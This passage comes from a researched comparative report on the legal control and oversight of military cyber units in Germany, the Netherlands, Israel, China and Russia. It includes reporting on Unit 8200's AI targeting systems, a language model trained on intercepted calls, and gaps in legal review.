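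The statute's requirements make sense for a battalion but are harder to apply to a few operators in Germany who enter a server on another continent, since no soldier crosses a border and a public debate could warn the target. If the operation supports a mission that the Bundestag has already approved, the government can argue that the existing mandate covers it. Otherwise, someone has to decide whether the intrusion is an armed deployment.

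### The Afghan phone network

That question arose after an unknown group kidnapped a German aid worker in Afghanistan in August 2015. According to Softpedia's *This was Germany's first offensive cyber-operation*, which relied on Der Spiegel's reporting, the CNO unit broke into an Afghan mobile phone operator's network to find the kidnappers and listen to their calls. It wanted to learn whether they meant to keep their side of the deal. They released the woman that October, and a commando unit on standby did not have to intervene.

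Der Spiegel revealed the operation almost a year later. The defence ministry declined to confirm it on security grounds, but a spokesman said that the members of parliament who review security matters would receive any relevant information, according to *Germany hacked Afghan firm to help free aid worker* (2016). The details therefore come from Der Spiegel's unnamed sources, and later press accounts repeated them.

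IBTimes UK's *German military hacked Afghan mobile operator to find hostage* called the hack Germany's first known offensive cyber operation. In the sense used here it was closer to spying, since nobody reported that the soldiers disrupted or altered anything. If they only collected information, the government could argue that they had not taken part in an armed operation and needed no Bundestag vote. The opposing argument is that they broke into a civilian company's network to support a possible armed rescue, so the Bundestag's mandate for Afghanistan had to cover the intrusion. It is doubtful that a mandate to train and advise Afghan forces did. The exception for rescues would have let the government act without a prior vote, but it would then have had to seek consent later, and there is no public sign that it did.

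A second legal difficulty was that a statute governs hacking by the BND, Germany's foreign intelligence service, but the Bundeswehr has no comparable law for its reconnaissance abroad. In 2020 the Constitutional Court held that the basic rights in the German constitution bind the BND even when it spies on foreigners abroad. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages' *Gesetzesvorbehalt bei der Fernmelde- und elektronischen Aufklärung der Bundeswehr im Ausland* (2020) examined whether the Bundeswehr's signals reconnaissance also needs a basis in statute.

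The Bundestag's vote is therefore least certain to apply to the cyber operations the Bundeswehr is most likely to find useful, which are those for spying. A study by the Berlin think tank SWP (2020) found that offensive military cyber operations were mainly valuable for spying, and less so for disruption or destruction. SWP expected them to be militarily useful only rarely in the Bundeswehr's typical missions, which take place in weak states with few computer networks.

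### Active cyber defence without the army

German ministers have tried for years to let some agency strike back at foreign hackers. Interior minister Alexander Dobrindt revived the idea in 2025 and gave the job mainly to the police. An early draft would have let the Federal Criminal Police Office (BKA) and the Federal Police delete data and disable servers abroad, according to heise online's *Draft Law*. In late May 2026 the cabinet approved the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Stärkung der Cybersicherheit* (2026). *Active cyber defence for Germany* (2026) reports that the bill would give both police forces and the federal cybersecurity agency new powers, including redirecting data traffic and deleting or modifying data. The government tabled it in the Bundestag on 22 June.

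Dobrindt calls this "active cyber defence" and rejects the word "hackback". Heise online's *Dobrindt* quotes him describing a hackback as an act of revenge, whereas the police would act to stop an attack. But he also wants the police to destroy attackers' infrastructure, and he told the Bundestag that the bill would move Germany from reconnaissance to defence (Dobrindt (2026), in *Rede des Bundesministers des Innern, Alexander Dobrindt, zur Stärkung der Cybersicherheit*). The difference in motive will matter little to the owner of a wiped server, especially if criminals had hijacked it without the owner's knowledge.

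There are two constitutional objections. The first is that averting danger is mostly a task for Germany's federal states, and the government's own 2023 security strategy proposed a constitutional amendment to give the federation this power. The detectives' union BDK (2025) supported Dobrindt's aim but warned that without such an amendment federal cyber defence would remain piecemeal. The second concerns foreign territory. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages (2026) examined whether cross-border measures are compatible with Article 26 of the constitution, which prohibits acts that disturb the peace between nations.

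Giving the job to the armed forces would not avoid these problems. A June 2026 paper in the Deutscher Bundestag states that the Bundeswehr might lawfully take such measures, but only in military self-defence, which would not stop attackers who stay below the threshold for it. Most attacks fall below that threshold, so the police bill covers the hostile activity that Germany faces every day. The rule on armed deployments does not apply to the police.

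### How much capability the separation costs

Defenders of strict separation accept a weaker cyber force in return for clearer accountability. The Dutch case gives some support to the idea that separation weakens the force. An attack can take months to prepare, but the Dutch command receives its authority to act only when the government decides to deploy it, and by then a crisis may already be days old. More money would not help if the command had to start from nothing at that point.

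Besides the law, a small budget and a shortage of staff constrain the Dutch command. It spent no more than €25 million a year in its early years, while US Cyber Command now controls nearly $4 billion. It wanted 150 cyber reservists, civilian specialists whom it could call on when needed, but had only 30 in November 2018 and 72 by October 2019. In questions to the government published by the Eerste Kamer (2026), senators pointed out that when the command's first trainees finished a new course in 2023, the team leader described them as ready to start but not yet fully skilled. In October 2026, Van Lanschot and Grinwis (2026) were still calling for a full cyber officer course in *Motie van het lid Van Lanschot c.s*.

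Brekelmans went further and told MPs that existing powers were broadly sufficient to carry out the 2025 strategy if the armed forces made full use of them. He was defending his own strategy, but the record of the mission teams partly supports his claim. The teams gave the command's staff a lawful route into foreign networks from 2018, yet shortages persisted. Yeşilgöz-Zegerius acknowledges that specialists are scarce but says the ministry can still recruit enough. She refuses to publish the number of vacancies because it would reveal how ready the force is, so outsiders cannot check her claim.

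Legal limits and staff shortages also reinforce each other. Skilled hackers join a military unit partly to do things that would be illegal elsewhere, and they improve by doing them. Exercises and a simulated network can replace only some of that experience. Elanor Boekholt-O'Sullivan, a former commander of the unit, complained that lawyers were blocking her experts' imagination and creativity. A larger budget would probably buy less capability in the Netherlands than in a country where operators work against real opponents every day.

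Merged organisations also need preparation and people. US Cyber Command shared a leader with the NSA and still spent months preparing its 2016 campaign against ISIL, and years later it lacked specialists in the most technical jobs. The Dutch could also ease the access problem without a merger. Parliament could let the command scout a limited set of military targets in peacetime, with the TIB approving each intrusion and the CTIVD overseeing it. The government would still decide whether to attack. Foreign governments that found Dutch soldiers in their networks might fear an attack, but they already fear one when they find the MIVD there.

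### Whether the activity moves out of sight

The accountability that separation is supposed to provide has been little tested. No Dutch cyber attack is publicly known to have gone through the Article 100 procedure, and the ministry did not use the missions in Mali or Iraq to try out the joint teams under it. In Germany, only one operation has become public, and voters learned of it from a magazine.

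In the Netherlands, cyber work has moved towards the intelligence services. Staff from the military cyber command operate under the intelligence act, and the services can disrupt an attacker's servers without the parliamentary debate that a deployment usually brings. There are no published figures on how often they do this, so it is impossible to say how much activity has shifted because of the limits on the command. Some of the growth would have happened anyway as foreign attacks increased.

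Dutch operations are still subject to checks after this shift. Politicians debate whether a deployment is wise, in public unless ministers choose the secret route. People who can see the files check whether hacks by the services are legal, and the TIB can block them. In that respect the services face stricter legal supervision than the command would. But the public no longer sees the political choice to keep up constant pressure on another state.

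Germany may follow a similar path. According to a 2026 statement by Sven Herpig of interface, a Berlin think tank, the government also plans intrusive cyber defence powers for the BND. An independent council of judges must approve the BND's hacking abroad in advance, but neither the BND nor the police needs a Bundestag mandate. Because several agencies could act against the same attacker, the detectives' union BDK wants the law to specify in advance which of them is in charge.

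The Bundeswehr's intelligence work is harder to oversee than the BND's. Ruckerbauer and Wetzling (2023), in *Zügellose Überwachung?*, point out that the previous coalition promised stronger control of all federal intelligence activities but did not settle which activities counted. They also found gaps in the oversight of the Bundeswehr's military intelligence branch, which does not belong to any of the three federal intelligence services. Soldiers who enter a foreign network only to collect information may therefore need neither a Bundestag vote nor the approval from judges that the BND would need for the same intrusion.

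## Israel: a signals intelligence unit that also builds targeting AI

Israel keeps its offensive cyber work inside military intelligence, unlike the Netherlands and Germany. Unit 8200, the army's signals intelligence unit, intercepts communications and reportedly attacks networks. It has also built software that proposes people and buildings for the air force to bomb. This makes it the clearest public case of a cyber and intelligence body that develops military AI.

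### The abandoned cyber command

Unit 8200 belongs to the Military Intelligence Directorate of the Israel Defense Forces (IDF). According to foreign reports, it helped create Stuxnet. A different branch, the C4I Directorate, runs the army's computers and defends its networks.

In June 2015 the chief of staff, Gadi Eizenkot, announced that he would merge the two sides in a new cyber corps. It was to rank with the navy and the air force and start work within two years, according to Ginsburg's *Army to establish unified cyber corps*. INSS, an Israeli think tank, explains in *Establishing an IDF Cyber Command* that the split had come to seem inadequate for operations that need long planning and exact timing. The army expected a contest over the new corps, and said that both directorates would start building it "in parallel" before it decided which of them the corps should grow out of.

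The army dropped the plan in May 2017. The senior officer who told reporters did not explain why, but Gross's *Army beefs up cyber-defense unit* cites Hebrew press reports that senior Military Intelligence officers had opposed giving up Unit 8200. Military Intelligence kept responsibility for both spying and attack, as Zitun's *IDF to invest billions in cyber operations* also reports. The C4I Directorate got a stronger defence unit with authority to counterattack, but the unit was smaller than planned because money was short.

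In an October 2018 lecture, published as *Cyberspace and the Israel Defense Forces* (Eizenkot, 2018), Eizenkot argued that a full merger would have meant too much trial and error in a critical field when fighting could break out at short notice. He also thought that Unit 8200's infrastructure had to work with the army's other cyber infrastructure. He still expected a single command one day, and noted that the Americans were considering splitting Cyber Command from the NSA.

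As in Norway, one directorate therefore decides whether an attack is worth the resulting loss of intelligence. The Israeli government does not publish who must approve a cyberattack, so outsiders know little about how these decisions are made in practice. They know more about the unit's AI, because soldiers who used it have talked to journalists.

### How the unit became a developer

During the 2006 war against Hezbollah in Lebanon, Israeli intelligence units typically did not share information with soldiers on the battlefield. Unit 8200 and the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, later built a common database known as "the pool". After that, according to a late 2024 Washington Post investigation republished by the NZ Herald, Unit 8200 was collecting more messages than its analysts could read. The unit's leaders considered hiring the American data-mining company Palantir, but chose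 to write their own software. In 2019 the army also created a targets division with hundreds of officers and soldiers to produce targets faster with AI.

Yossi Sariel took command of Unit 8200 in February 2021. In a book published under a pen name, he described human analysts as a "bottleneck" in both finding and approving targets. Under his command, the unit cut Arabic specialists, disbanded some groups that did not work on data mining and removed several leaders it considered resistant to AI. By October 2023, 60% of its staff worked in engineering and technology, twice the share a decade earlier.

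Some officers distrusted the AI tools' results. Internal audits found that some Arabic-language tools missed important slang and that one tool was less accurate than a human officer. Reports to senior commanders did not show whether a finding came from an analyst or an algorithm, so the commanders could not give less weight to the less reliable source.

On 7 October 2023 Hamas, the armed group that ruled Gaza, led an attack on southern Israel that killed about 1,200 people. Two former senior commanders think the focus on AI was a significant reason for the surprise, because it had made it harder for analysts to warn top commanders. They cited an experienced analyst who had found Hamas's plans for breaching the border and could not get a meeting with the unit's commanders in time, though former commanders may be quick to blame a successor.

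### From data to strike

Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, proposes structures to target. Its algorithms search intercepted messages, satellite images and social networks for signs of tunnels, rocket launchers and other military sites. One of them compares years of satellite images to find small changes in the ground where someone may have buried a launcher, cutting a week of work to about 30 minutes. The software suggests coordinates, an analyst vets them, and a senior officer adds the target to the "target bank", a list of prepared targets that includes both sites and people.

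Aviv Kochavi, chief of staff until early 2023, said the army had once produced about 50 targets a year in Gaza, whereas the new system produced 100 a day during the May 2021 war. He is quoted in *‘A mass assassination factory’*, a November 2023 investigation by the Israeli-Palestinian news site +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner, Local Call. A member of the targets division told the two outlets that superiors judged staff by how many targets they produced.

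Lavender proposes people. The main account of it is +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), for which six intelligence officers who had worked with targeting AI during the Gaza war spoke anonymously. They and the Post's sources describe roughly this sequence:

1. Engineers feed the software data on known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. It learns what they have in common, such as changing phones often or sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant.
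2. The software looks for the same features in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents, and gives nearly everyone a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they are to be a militant.
3. Officers set a threshold, and people who score above it become potential targets.
4. An officer checks each name.
5. Tracking programs, one of them called "Where's Daddy?", alert a targeting officer when the person enters the family home. After an estimate of civilian deaths, the air force may bomb the house.

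According to the officers, Lavender at first only assisted analysts. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found that Lavender had correctly linked 90% of them to Hamas. The army then allowed officers to use its lists without examining the underlying intelligence. At its peak, the system marked about 37,000 people. A senior officer, whom the article calls B., said he spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that the target was a man, because the groups' military wings have no women.

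A 10% error rate among 37,000 people would mean that 3,700 were wrongly marked, but the real figure could be quite different. The sample tested whether someone was linked to Hamas. The army's own rules define lawful targets more narrowly, as people who belong to an armed group's military wing or take a direct part in fighting. B. said officers lowered the threshold on days without enough targets, and at times the software started to mark police and civil defence workers. A sample taken at one threshold gives little information about the errors at a lower one. Someone who worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training data had included civil defence workers.

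Other mistakes came later in the sequence. A man marked as a target might have given his phone to a son or brother, and the tracking software would then lead the air force to the wrong person. Checking that the voice on the line was male would not catch this error, since the son or brother is also male.

Two of the officers said that in the first weeks the army allowed strikes expected to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant. It accepted more than 100 for a few senior commanders. In the American-led war against ISIL, by comparison, a general needed special permission from the head of US Central Command for a strike that might kill 15 civilians.

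Estimates of civilian deaths could be crude. A soldier told the Post that his unit had to assess about 50 buildings in northern Gaza by counting the phones connected to a nearby mast and comparing the total with the district's normal population. If the result suggested that a building was no more than a quarter full, the software showed a green light and a commander could consider the strike. The method missed children without phones and anyone whose battery had died.

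### The army's account

The IDF rejects this picture. It told the Guardian that Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, according to Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024). Its fullest explanation is IDF (2024), last updated on 19 October 2026. Under the official procedure described there, a trained analyst must identify every target and an authorised intelligence officer must approve it. An operational commander then decides on the strike after weighing the military advantage against the expected harm to civilians in that case. The IDF also says that analysts may not rely on either tool alone and that Lavender is not a list of people whom the army may attack.

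The army's explanation leaves out scores, thresholds and error rates. +972 Magazine obtained footage of a 2023 lecture by the head of Unit 8200's data science and AI centre, who described software that identifies "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants. He said that officers rank the results and choose the threshold, and he stressed that people make the final decisions. The lecture strongly supports the reports of a scoring system, whatever the army now calls the system.

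Less is certain about the human check. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* cautions that outsiders cannot fully test the claims unless the army opens its systems. The Post's interviews with more than a dozen people partly support the six officers' accounts. Before the war, analysts needed two pieces of human intelligence to confirm a Lavender prediction, and the army reduced this to one when the war began. Some poorly trained soldiers sought no confirmation. But the Post also reported that vetting took between three minutes and five hours, so B.'s 20 seconds was not the practice everywhere.

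The officers' accounts are not entirely consistent either. One told +972 Magazine that mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two, then stopped mainly to save bombs. If so, it ended at about the time when, according to others, the army first let officers adopt Lavender's lists wholesale. The number of people marked is therefore a poor guide to how many were killed because of Lavender, and no public source has established that figure.

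Some of the disagreement may arise because practice differs from the rules. A procedure can require an analyst to examine each target, while a tired officer under pressure for targets only glances at each name. The accounts of civilian deaths contradict each other directly if they describe the same weeks. The army says it never approves strikes by category, while its own officers describe fixed limits on civilian deaths for whole ranks of militants.

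The argument resumed in September 2026, when a film repeated the claim that the army had approved strikes expected to kill hundreds of civilians. The army denied the claim, according to Elisha Ben Kimon (2026) on the Israeli news site Ynet.

### A language model trained on intercepted calls

Unit 8200 has also used its intercepts to train a large language model, the type of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians*, published in March 2025 with Local Call and the Guardian, reports that the training data included about 100 billion words of Arabic, obtained in part by monitoring Palestinians. Three Israeli security sources confirmed the project. An intelligence officer who said he led it had described it at a 2024 conference in Tel Aviv.

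The unit first asked OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, for direct access to its model, which the unit wanted to run on an internal system cut off from the internet. OpenAI refused. Commercial models also performed poorly on spoken Arabic dialects, which people rarely write online. After October 2023 the unit drew on reservists who worked in civilian life at Google, Meta, Microsoft and the Israeli company AI21 Labs. The unit's own model was still in training in the second half of 2024, and the journalists could not establish whether the army had started using it.

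Smaller language models were already in use in the occupied West Bank. They transcribe and translate calls, and can search for people who express anger at the occupation or a wish to attack soldiers. Commanders who don't know Arabic can now read the material themselves and choose whom to arrest. Sources said that this had greatly increased the number of arrests, and that a vague suspicion was often enough to hold someone for six months without trial. The army responded only that professionals use such tools through a rigorous process that ensures accuracy.

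Training a model on intercepts also changes the reasons for collecting them. An ordinary call in which someone says they are waiting outside a school to pick up a friend has no intelligence value, but one source called such calls "gold" for training. A rule that allowed interception only of suspects would remove most of the model's training data. The reporting on Unit 8200 doesn't mention any outside approval of collection of the kind used in Britain, Canada and the Netherlands.

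### Microsoft cuts off some services

The most visible outside intervention came from a supplier, Microsoft. On 6 August 2025 the Guardian reported that the army was storing recordings of Palestinians' calls from Gaza and the West Bank on Microsoft's Azure cloud service. Microsoft (2025) announced a formal review nine days later and hired the law firm Covington & Burling to conduct it. Microsoft's standard terms forbid customers to use its technology for mass surveillance of civilians.

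On 25 September 2025, Microsoft's president, Smith, told staff that the company had disabled certain cloud storage and AI services for a unit of the Israeli defence ministry. *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (Smith, 2025) did not name the unit, but the Guardian identified it as Unit 8200. Microsoft's review had found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's report, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands. Because of its privacy commitments, Microsoft did not look at the stored material and relied on its own business records. Smith acknowledged that the Guardian's sources had information the company could not access.

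The decision had limited effect. According to the Guardian report quoted by BHRRC, an organisation that tracks companies' human rights records, the unit planned to move the data to Amazon's cloud. Microsoft still sells the ministry software, cloud computing and AI services, including translation. Microsoft ended the review in June 2026 with its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, in which it promised stricter checks before it signs national security contracts and a channel for employees to report concerns. A month earlier, JNS, a Jewish news agency, carried a report that Microsoft was examining its Israeli office's defence work and that several managers had left.

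A supplier can act quickly, as Microsoft did, and can withdraw a service without a state's consent. But it enforces its own terms rather than the law of war, and Microsoft's published findings concern surveillance, not bombing. The Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic is also about how far a supplier may limit military use. Unit 8200 does not face such limits on the models it builds itself, because no outside company can switch them off.

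### What the military lawyers review

The Military Advocate General, the army's chief lawyer, heads the legal corps, whose International Law Department advises commanders on targeting. Five people told the Post that a senior officer and a military lawyer had to validate each proposed target before it entered the target bank.

They also help set general rules. Before the war, the department's rules allowed the army to kill a senior militant at home even with civilians nearby, and the army reserved such strikes for a few dozen people. After 7 October, the army extended these strikes to every member of Hamas's military wing. An officer who served in a targeting room told +972 Magazine that the department had never given such "sweeping approval" for so many civilian deaths. If he is right, the lawyers approved a whole class of strikes, and officers then applied that approval to names from a list.

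People quite far down the chain of command could use that approval. One source said he had added about 1,200 people to a tracking system on his own initiative because the number of strikes had fallen. In retrospect, he considered it a serious decision that nobody at a high level had made.

The army describes legal checks on each strike, but there is no public sign that lawyers have reviewed the Lavender or Gospel software itself. Israel reviews new weapons, though not under Article 36. However, it may not regard a program that advises analysts as a weapon, and calling Lavender a database makes that position easier to argue.

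The Military Advocate General's office, which advises on the rules, also decides whether to open criminal investigations into soldiers' conduct, so it judges whether soldiers who followed its advice broke the law. Israel's Supreme Court required more than this for targeted killings in 2006, when it held that the army needs well-founded information about each target and that an independent investigation must follow each strike.

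Such investigations can take years. In 2002 the air force killed Salah Shehade, the head of Hamas's military wing, with a bomb that also killed his wife, his daughter and 14 other civilians. A government commission did not report until 2011. It found the harm disproportionate in hindsight, blamed faulty intelligence and saw no grounds for prosecution. A similar inquiry for each strike would be impossible in a war where the army attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days.

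No Israeli court is known to have ruled on either system. South Africa's genocide case against Israel at the International Court of Justice raises the question of whether software made crucial bombing decisions, but the court is judging the state's conduct as a whole. Sariel announced in September 2024 that he would step down. He was under pressure over the failure to foresee the Hamas attack, not over targeting. By June 2026 he had founded an AI company, Alma Labs, that was seeking work from Israeli government agencies, according to The Yeshiva World's *EX-8200 CHIEF*.

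### When the owner of the data builds the software

Unit 8200 became an AI developer because it already had intercepts too secret to give to most companies and engineers who knew how to handle them. The unit can therefore choose what to collect, decide who counts as a militant in the training data, build the model and use the results. Intelligence staff also reportedly ran the accuracy test that led the army to rely on Lavender. These choices affect one another, and the people best placed to notice a mistake work for the organisation that made it.

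The army and the defence ministry are now creating other organisations for military AI. *Israel creates hub to hasten military AI, autonomy research* (Greenberg, 2025) reports on a new research centre for AI and autonomous systems. On 2 November 2026 the chief of staff, Eyal Zamir, announced a new branch for AI and unmanned systems, according to The Yeshiva World's *AI REVOLUTION*. Hatoni (2026) quotes him as saying that the army has a duty to lead the world in adopting such technology. A separate branch could partly separate those who own the data from those who build the tools. But it would still need Unit 8200's intercepts, and the unit's directorate kept its cyber work in 2017, when the army last tried to create a new body for that work.

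A new branch would not by itself change what the lawyers review. A lawyer with one target file can ask whether the evidence against the target is good enough and how many civilians are likely to be in the building. The file does not show who was in the training data, where officers had set the threshold that morning or how many other names above it were wrong. A formula that undercounts children does so in every building, but each estimate may look reasonable on its own.

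The law of war requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify their targets. An army that expects one name in ten to be wrong must decide whether a 20-second check meets that standard, and it must decide this for the whole list before the first file reaches a lawyer. According to the officers, the army made that decision after testing a few hundred names. No public record shows who made it or whether a lawyer agreed to it.

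## China and Russia: central control and rival services without independent review

Outsiders who study Chinese and Russian cyber units have little testimony from insiders, such as the accounts Israeli soldiers gave journalists of the targeting software they used. They infer what they can about Chinese units from job advertisements and procurement notices, and learn about Russian operations mainly from victims and American indictments. These sources suggest that the two states organise their hackers in opposite ways. Xi Jinping, the leader of China's Communist Party, has put the army's cyber units directly under the Central Military Commission, the party body which he chairs and which commands the armed forces. Vladimir Putin has let several intelligence services compete. Neither state is known to have an independent body like Canada's review agency, which inspects cyber operations and publishes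 its findings.

### The Strategic Support Force, 2015 to 2024

Until the end of 2015, the General Staff of China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), divided much of the cyber work between two departments. The Third Department intercepted communications and scouted foreign networks. The Fourth handled cyberattacks and electronic warfare, such as jamming an enemy's radar. On 31 December 2015, Xi created the Strategic Support Force, whose Network Systems Department took over both jobs. A parallel department ran satellites and space launches. *A Disturbance in the Force* (Dahm, 2024) estimates that the whole force may have had 200,000 to 250,000 people, more than almost any NATO military.

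The merger went further than the American dual-hat, because a single department under one lieutenant general now handled spying, attacks and jamming. The force above that department was less unified, because its central staff held the same rank as the space and network departments it was supposed to direct and so had limited control over them. According to Jamestown Foundation's *Planned Obsolescence* (2024), the force also apparently never created units combining the two departments.

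Xi Jinping dissolved the Strategic Support Force on 19 April 2024. Its departments became the Aerospace Force and the Cyberspace Force, and its communications branch became the Information Support Force. All three answer directly to the Central Military Commission.

Analysts still disagree about why China disbanded the Strategic Support Force. The Jamestown analysis suggests that Xi always meant it to be temporary, so that scattered units could mature before becoming separate forces. Joel Wuthnow, an American specialist on the PLA, said in C4ISRNET's *Why China axed the Strategic Support Force and reshuffled the military* (2024) that it had become an unnecessary layer of management that kept Xi from seeing what the army was doing in space and cyberspace. Others point to a loss of trust in its leaders. Its commander, Ju Qiansheng, had not appeared in public since summer 2023, and its former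 chief of staff, Li Shangfu, lost his post as defence minister that October.

The Pentagon's 2023 report on the Chinese military already used the new names for the space and cyber forces. A sudden decision in April 2024 is therefore unlikely, but the names could reflect either a long-standing plan or a reaction to the scandals of 2023. *Force Design for the Twenty-First Century Fight* (2025), from the Washington think tank CSIS, draws the narrower lesson, for Americans who want a separate cyber service, that putting units in one organisation does not make them work together.

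### Inside the Cyberspace Force

When China broke up its Strategic Support Force in 2024, it kept cyberattack and signals intelligence together in the Cyberspace Force. According to the US Department of War's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025*, that force is responsible for cyber and electronic warfare, technical reconnaissance, and psychological and influence operations.

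Costello (2025), in *The Cyberspace Force*, worked out the force's structure from thousands of recruitment notices, purchasing documents, academic papers and news reports. Five regional bases collect intelligence, and each roughly matches one of the PLA's theatre commands, the headquarters that would direct a war in a given region. A separate Cyberspace Operations Base in Beijing carries out attacks, jamming and psychological warfare for the whole country, and employs researchers who look for software flaws. The regional bases support the theatre commands but answer to the Cyberspace Force, which Costello thinks is partly meant to stop any theatre commander from becoming a rival power centre.

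Costello also credits centralisation with improving discipline. Before the reforms, Chinese military hackers were known for noisy break-ins, private work on the side and stealing business secrets. They have since concentrated on intelligence targets and on preparing for war. But Xi also agreed with Obama in 2015 to restrain some hacking, so the reorganisation may not be the only cause.

Preparation for war includes hiding in foreign infrastructure. The Department of War reports that the Chinese operation known as Volt Typhoon gained hidden access to critical infrastructure in the United States and could disrupt an American mobilisation. China has published no rule on who may approve such an intrusion or turn it into an attack. The commission heads the chain of command and can forbid an operation, but outsiders cannot tell from this whether it approves each one. Analysts disagree even on the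 Cyberspace Force's rank. Dahm places it one step below a theatre command, while Takshashila Institution's *New Frontiers in China’s Military Organisation* (2025) puts it on the same level.

### Hackers for hire

The Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service, is separate from the army and runs its own foreign hacking. It and the police ministry work largely through provincial and city offices, which buy hacking from private companies. In February 2024 somebody leaked internal files of one such company, i-Soon. According to BfV, Germany's domestic intelligence service, the files included contract books, lists of employees, details of targets and log files from hacked telephone companies in Asia. Experts who examined the files for Krebs on Security's *New Leak Shows Business Side of China's APT Menace* (2024) believed they were genuine.

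The files list 120 contracts. Jamestown Foundation's *Foreign Intelligence Hackers and Their Place in the PRC Intelligence Community* cites a count by the research group Natto:

| Client | Contracts |
|---|---|
| Police offices | 66 |
| State security offices | 22 |
| The PLA | 1 |
| Other agencies, institutes, state companies and universities | 31 |

All the firm's clients were at provincial level or below. Its single army contract was the only one marked secret. The count covers only this firm, so it doesn't measure how much the army relies on other contractors. The Department of War attributes Salt Typhoon, the 2024 spying campaign against American telephone companies, to a Chinese cybersecurity firm.

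Dakota Cary, a China consultant at the security company SentinelOne, told Krebs on Security that government targeting needs drive a competitive market of hackers for hire. A provincial office can therefore start a foreign intrusion by signing a contract. In March 2025 American prosecutors charged eight employees of the company i-Soon and two Chinese police officers, alleging that i-Soon sometimes broke into networks on its own initiative and then offered the stolen data to government offices. If so, officials approved a purchase only after the intrusion had taken place.

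Xi's reorganisation of the army did not affect this market. However, the leaked material is about spying and does not show that local offices can order sabotage.

### Loyalty in place of legal review

China has joined Additional Protocol I, so Article 36 obliges it to review new weapons. The Lieber Institute's *Compliance by Design III* notes that China, unlike many Western states, does not publish detailed review procedures. A secret procedure may exist, but outsiders cannot tell who conducts the reviews, whether they include cyber tools, or whether a lawyer has ever rejected a weapon.

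China has been more open about the weapons it would ban. In a 2022 paper for the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, it described unacceptable systems as lethal, free of human control throughout their task, impossible to stop once started, indiscriminate, and able to evolve on their own. A weapon would apparently need all five traits to be banned, so the ban would not cover a system that an officer can still switch off.

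The PLA publishes much more about political obedience. It is the armed wing of the party, and political officers and party committees work alongside its commanders. In February 2025 the commission revised the army's basic regulations, newly emphasizing combat effectiveness and continuing to stress political loyalty. Further disciplinary rules followed at the end of that year, and AFP's *China issues new rules to keep senior military officials in check* (2026) reports another set, for top officers, in May 2026. Enforcing these rules can catch an officer who steals or disobeys, but it does not establish whether malware can distinguish a military server from a hospital's.

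The purges that accompany these rules have also removed most of the commission's members. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, a vice chairman, and Liu Zhenli, who ran the joint staff. That left two of the seven members: Xi and Zhang Shengmin, who made his career in discipline inspection. Lim (2026) argues in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* that the commission can no longer work as a committee and that Xi may prefer to command through his personal staff. On that reading, the cyber forces now answer to Xi himself, which protects him from the army but leaves no institution able to review his orders to them for mistakes.

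### Who runs the army's AI work

At a Politburo session in July 2026, Xi called for wider military use of "unmanned intelligent technologies" (Varma, 2026, *Enhance use of AI to develop intelligent military*). RAND researchers find that China's army regards integrating AI into its operations as essential to Xi's goals (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026, *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*). Outsiders have not identified one office in charge of this work, though they know more about what the army buys.

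*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examined more than 9,000 requests for bids that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. Buyers wanted software to support targeting, predict unrest from news and social media, find American ships and submarines, and produce deepfakes. Most projects had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests that the PLA was experimenting rather than running one large programme.

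A companion study, *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), found 2,857 AI-related contract awards from the same two years. State-owned companies and defence-linked research institutes were eleven of the top fifteen suppliers, but nearly three quarters of the 338 suppliers with at least two contracts were firms that declared no state ownership. The awards with published values totalled only $535.5 million, and neither study could include classified contracts. Purchasing records also cannot show who decides that a system is ready for service, or how widely units use it. Nouwens (2025), in *AI and the PLA’s New Revolution in Military Affairs*, concludes that there is too little reliable information to measure how far the army has integrated AI.

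Official policy on command is easier to find. Lim searched more than 145,000 articles in the army's newspaper, the PLA Daily, and found that it insists human commanders must keep the final decision because only they can bear responsibility for war. Articles that said so explicitly rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. Articles mentioning AI rose from 967 to 2,513 over the same period, so explicit statements of the policy grew only slightly faster than coverage of AI. In October 2026 the newspaper returned to the theme in *Military Rules Before Algorithms* (2026), which argues that new weapons have never changed war through technology alone. Lim warns that the articles show what the army is willing to say and can't establish what its officers do.

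The policy may be hard to follow. Probasco and her colleagues report that the army sees decision-support software as a way to compensate for weaknesses in its officer corps. Lim expects the purges to make that software less reliable, because frightened officers may exaggerate their units' readiness and the software will use their reports as accurate data. Systems that rely on satellite images or sonar are less exposed to this problem. The newspaper often publishes articles about bad data, but Lim found none that connected it with the purges. The leadership knows that false reporting occurs, because it has punished it, but the inspectors who would have to find the false reports are part of the campaign that gives officers a reason to write them.

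### Russia's rival services

Russia has three main intelligence services with hackers. The GRU, officially the Main Directorate of the General Staff, is military intelligence and also oversees special forces. The FSB is the domestic security service, but it also works abroad and took over part of a former signals intelligence agency. The SVR is the foreign intelligence service. According to CEPA, a Washington think tank, Russia never launched a cyber command, and the General Staff's Eighth Directorate also helps supervise the army's cyber troops.

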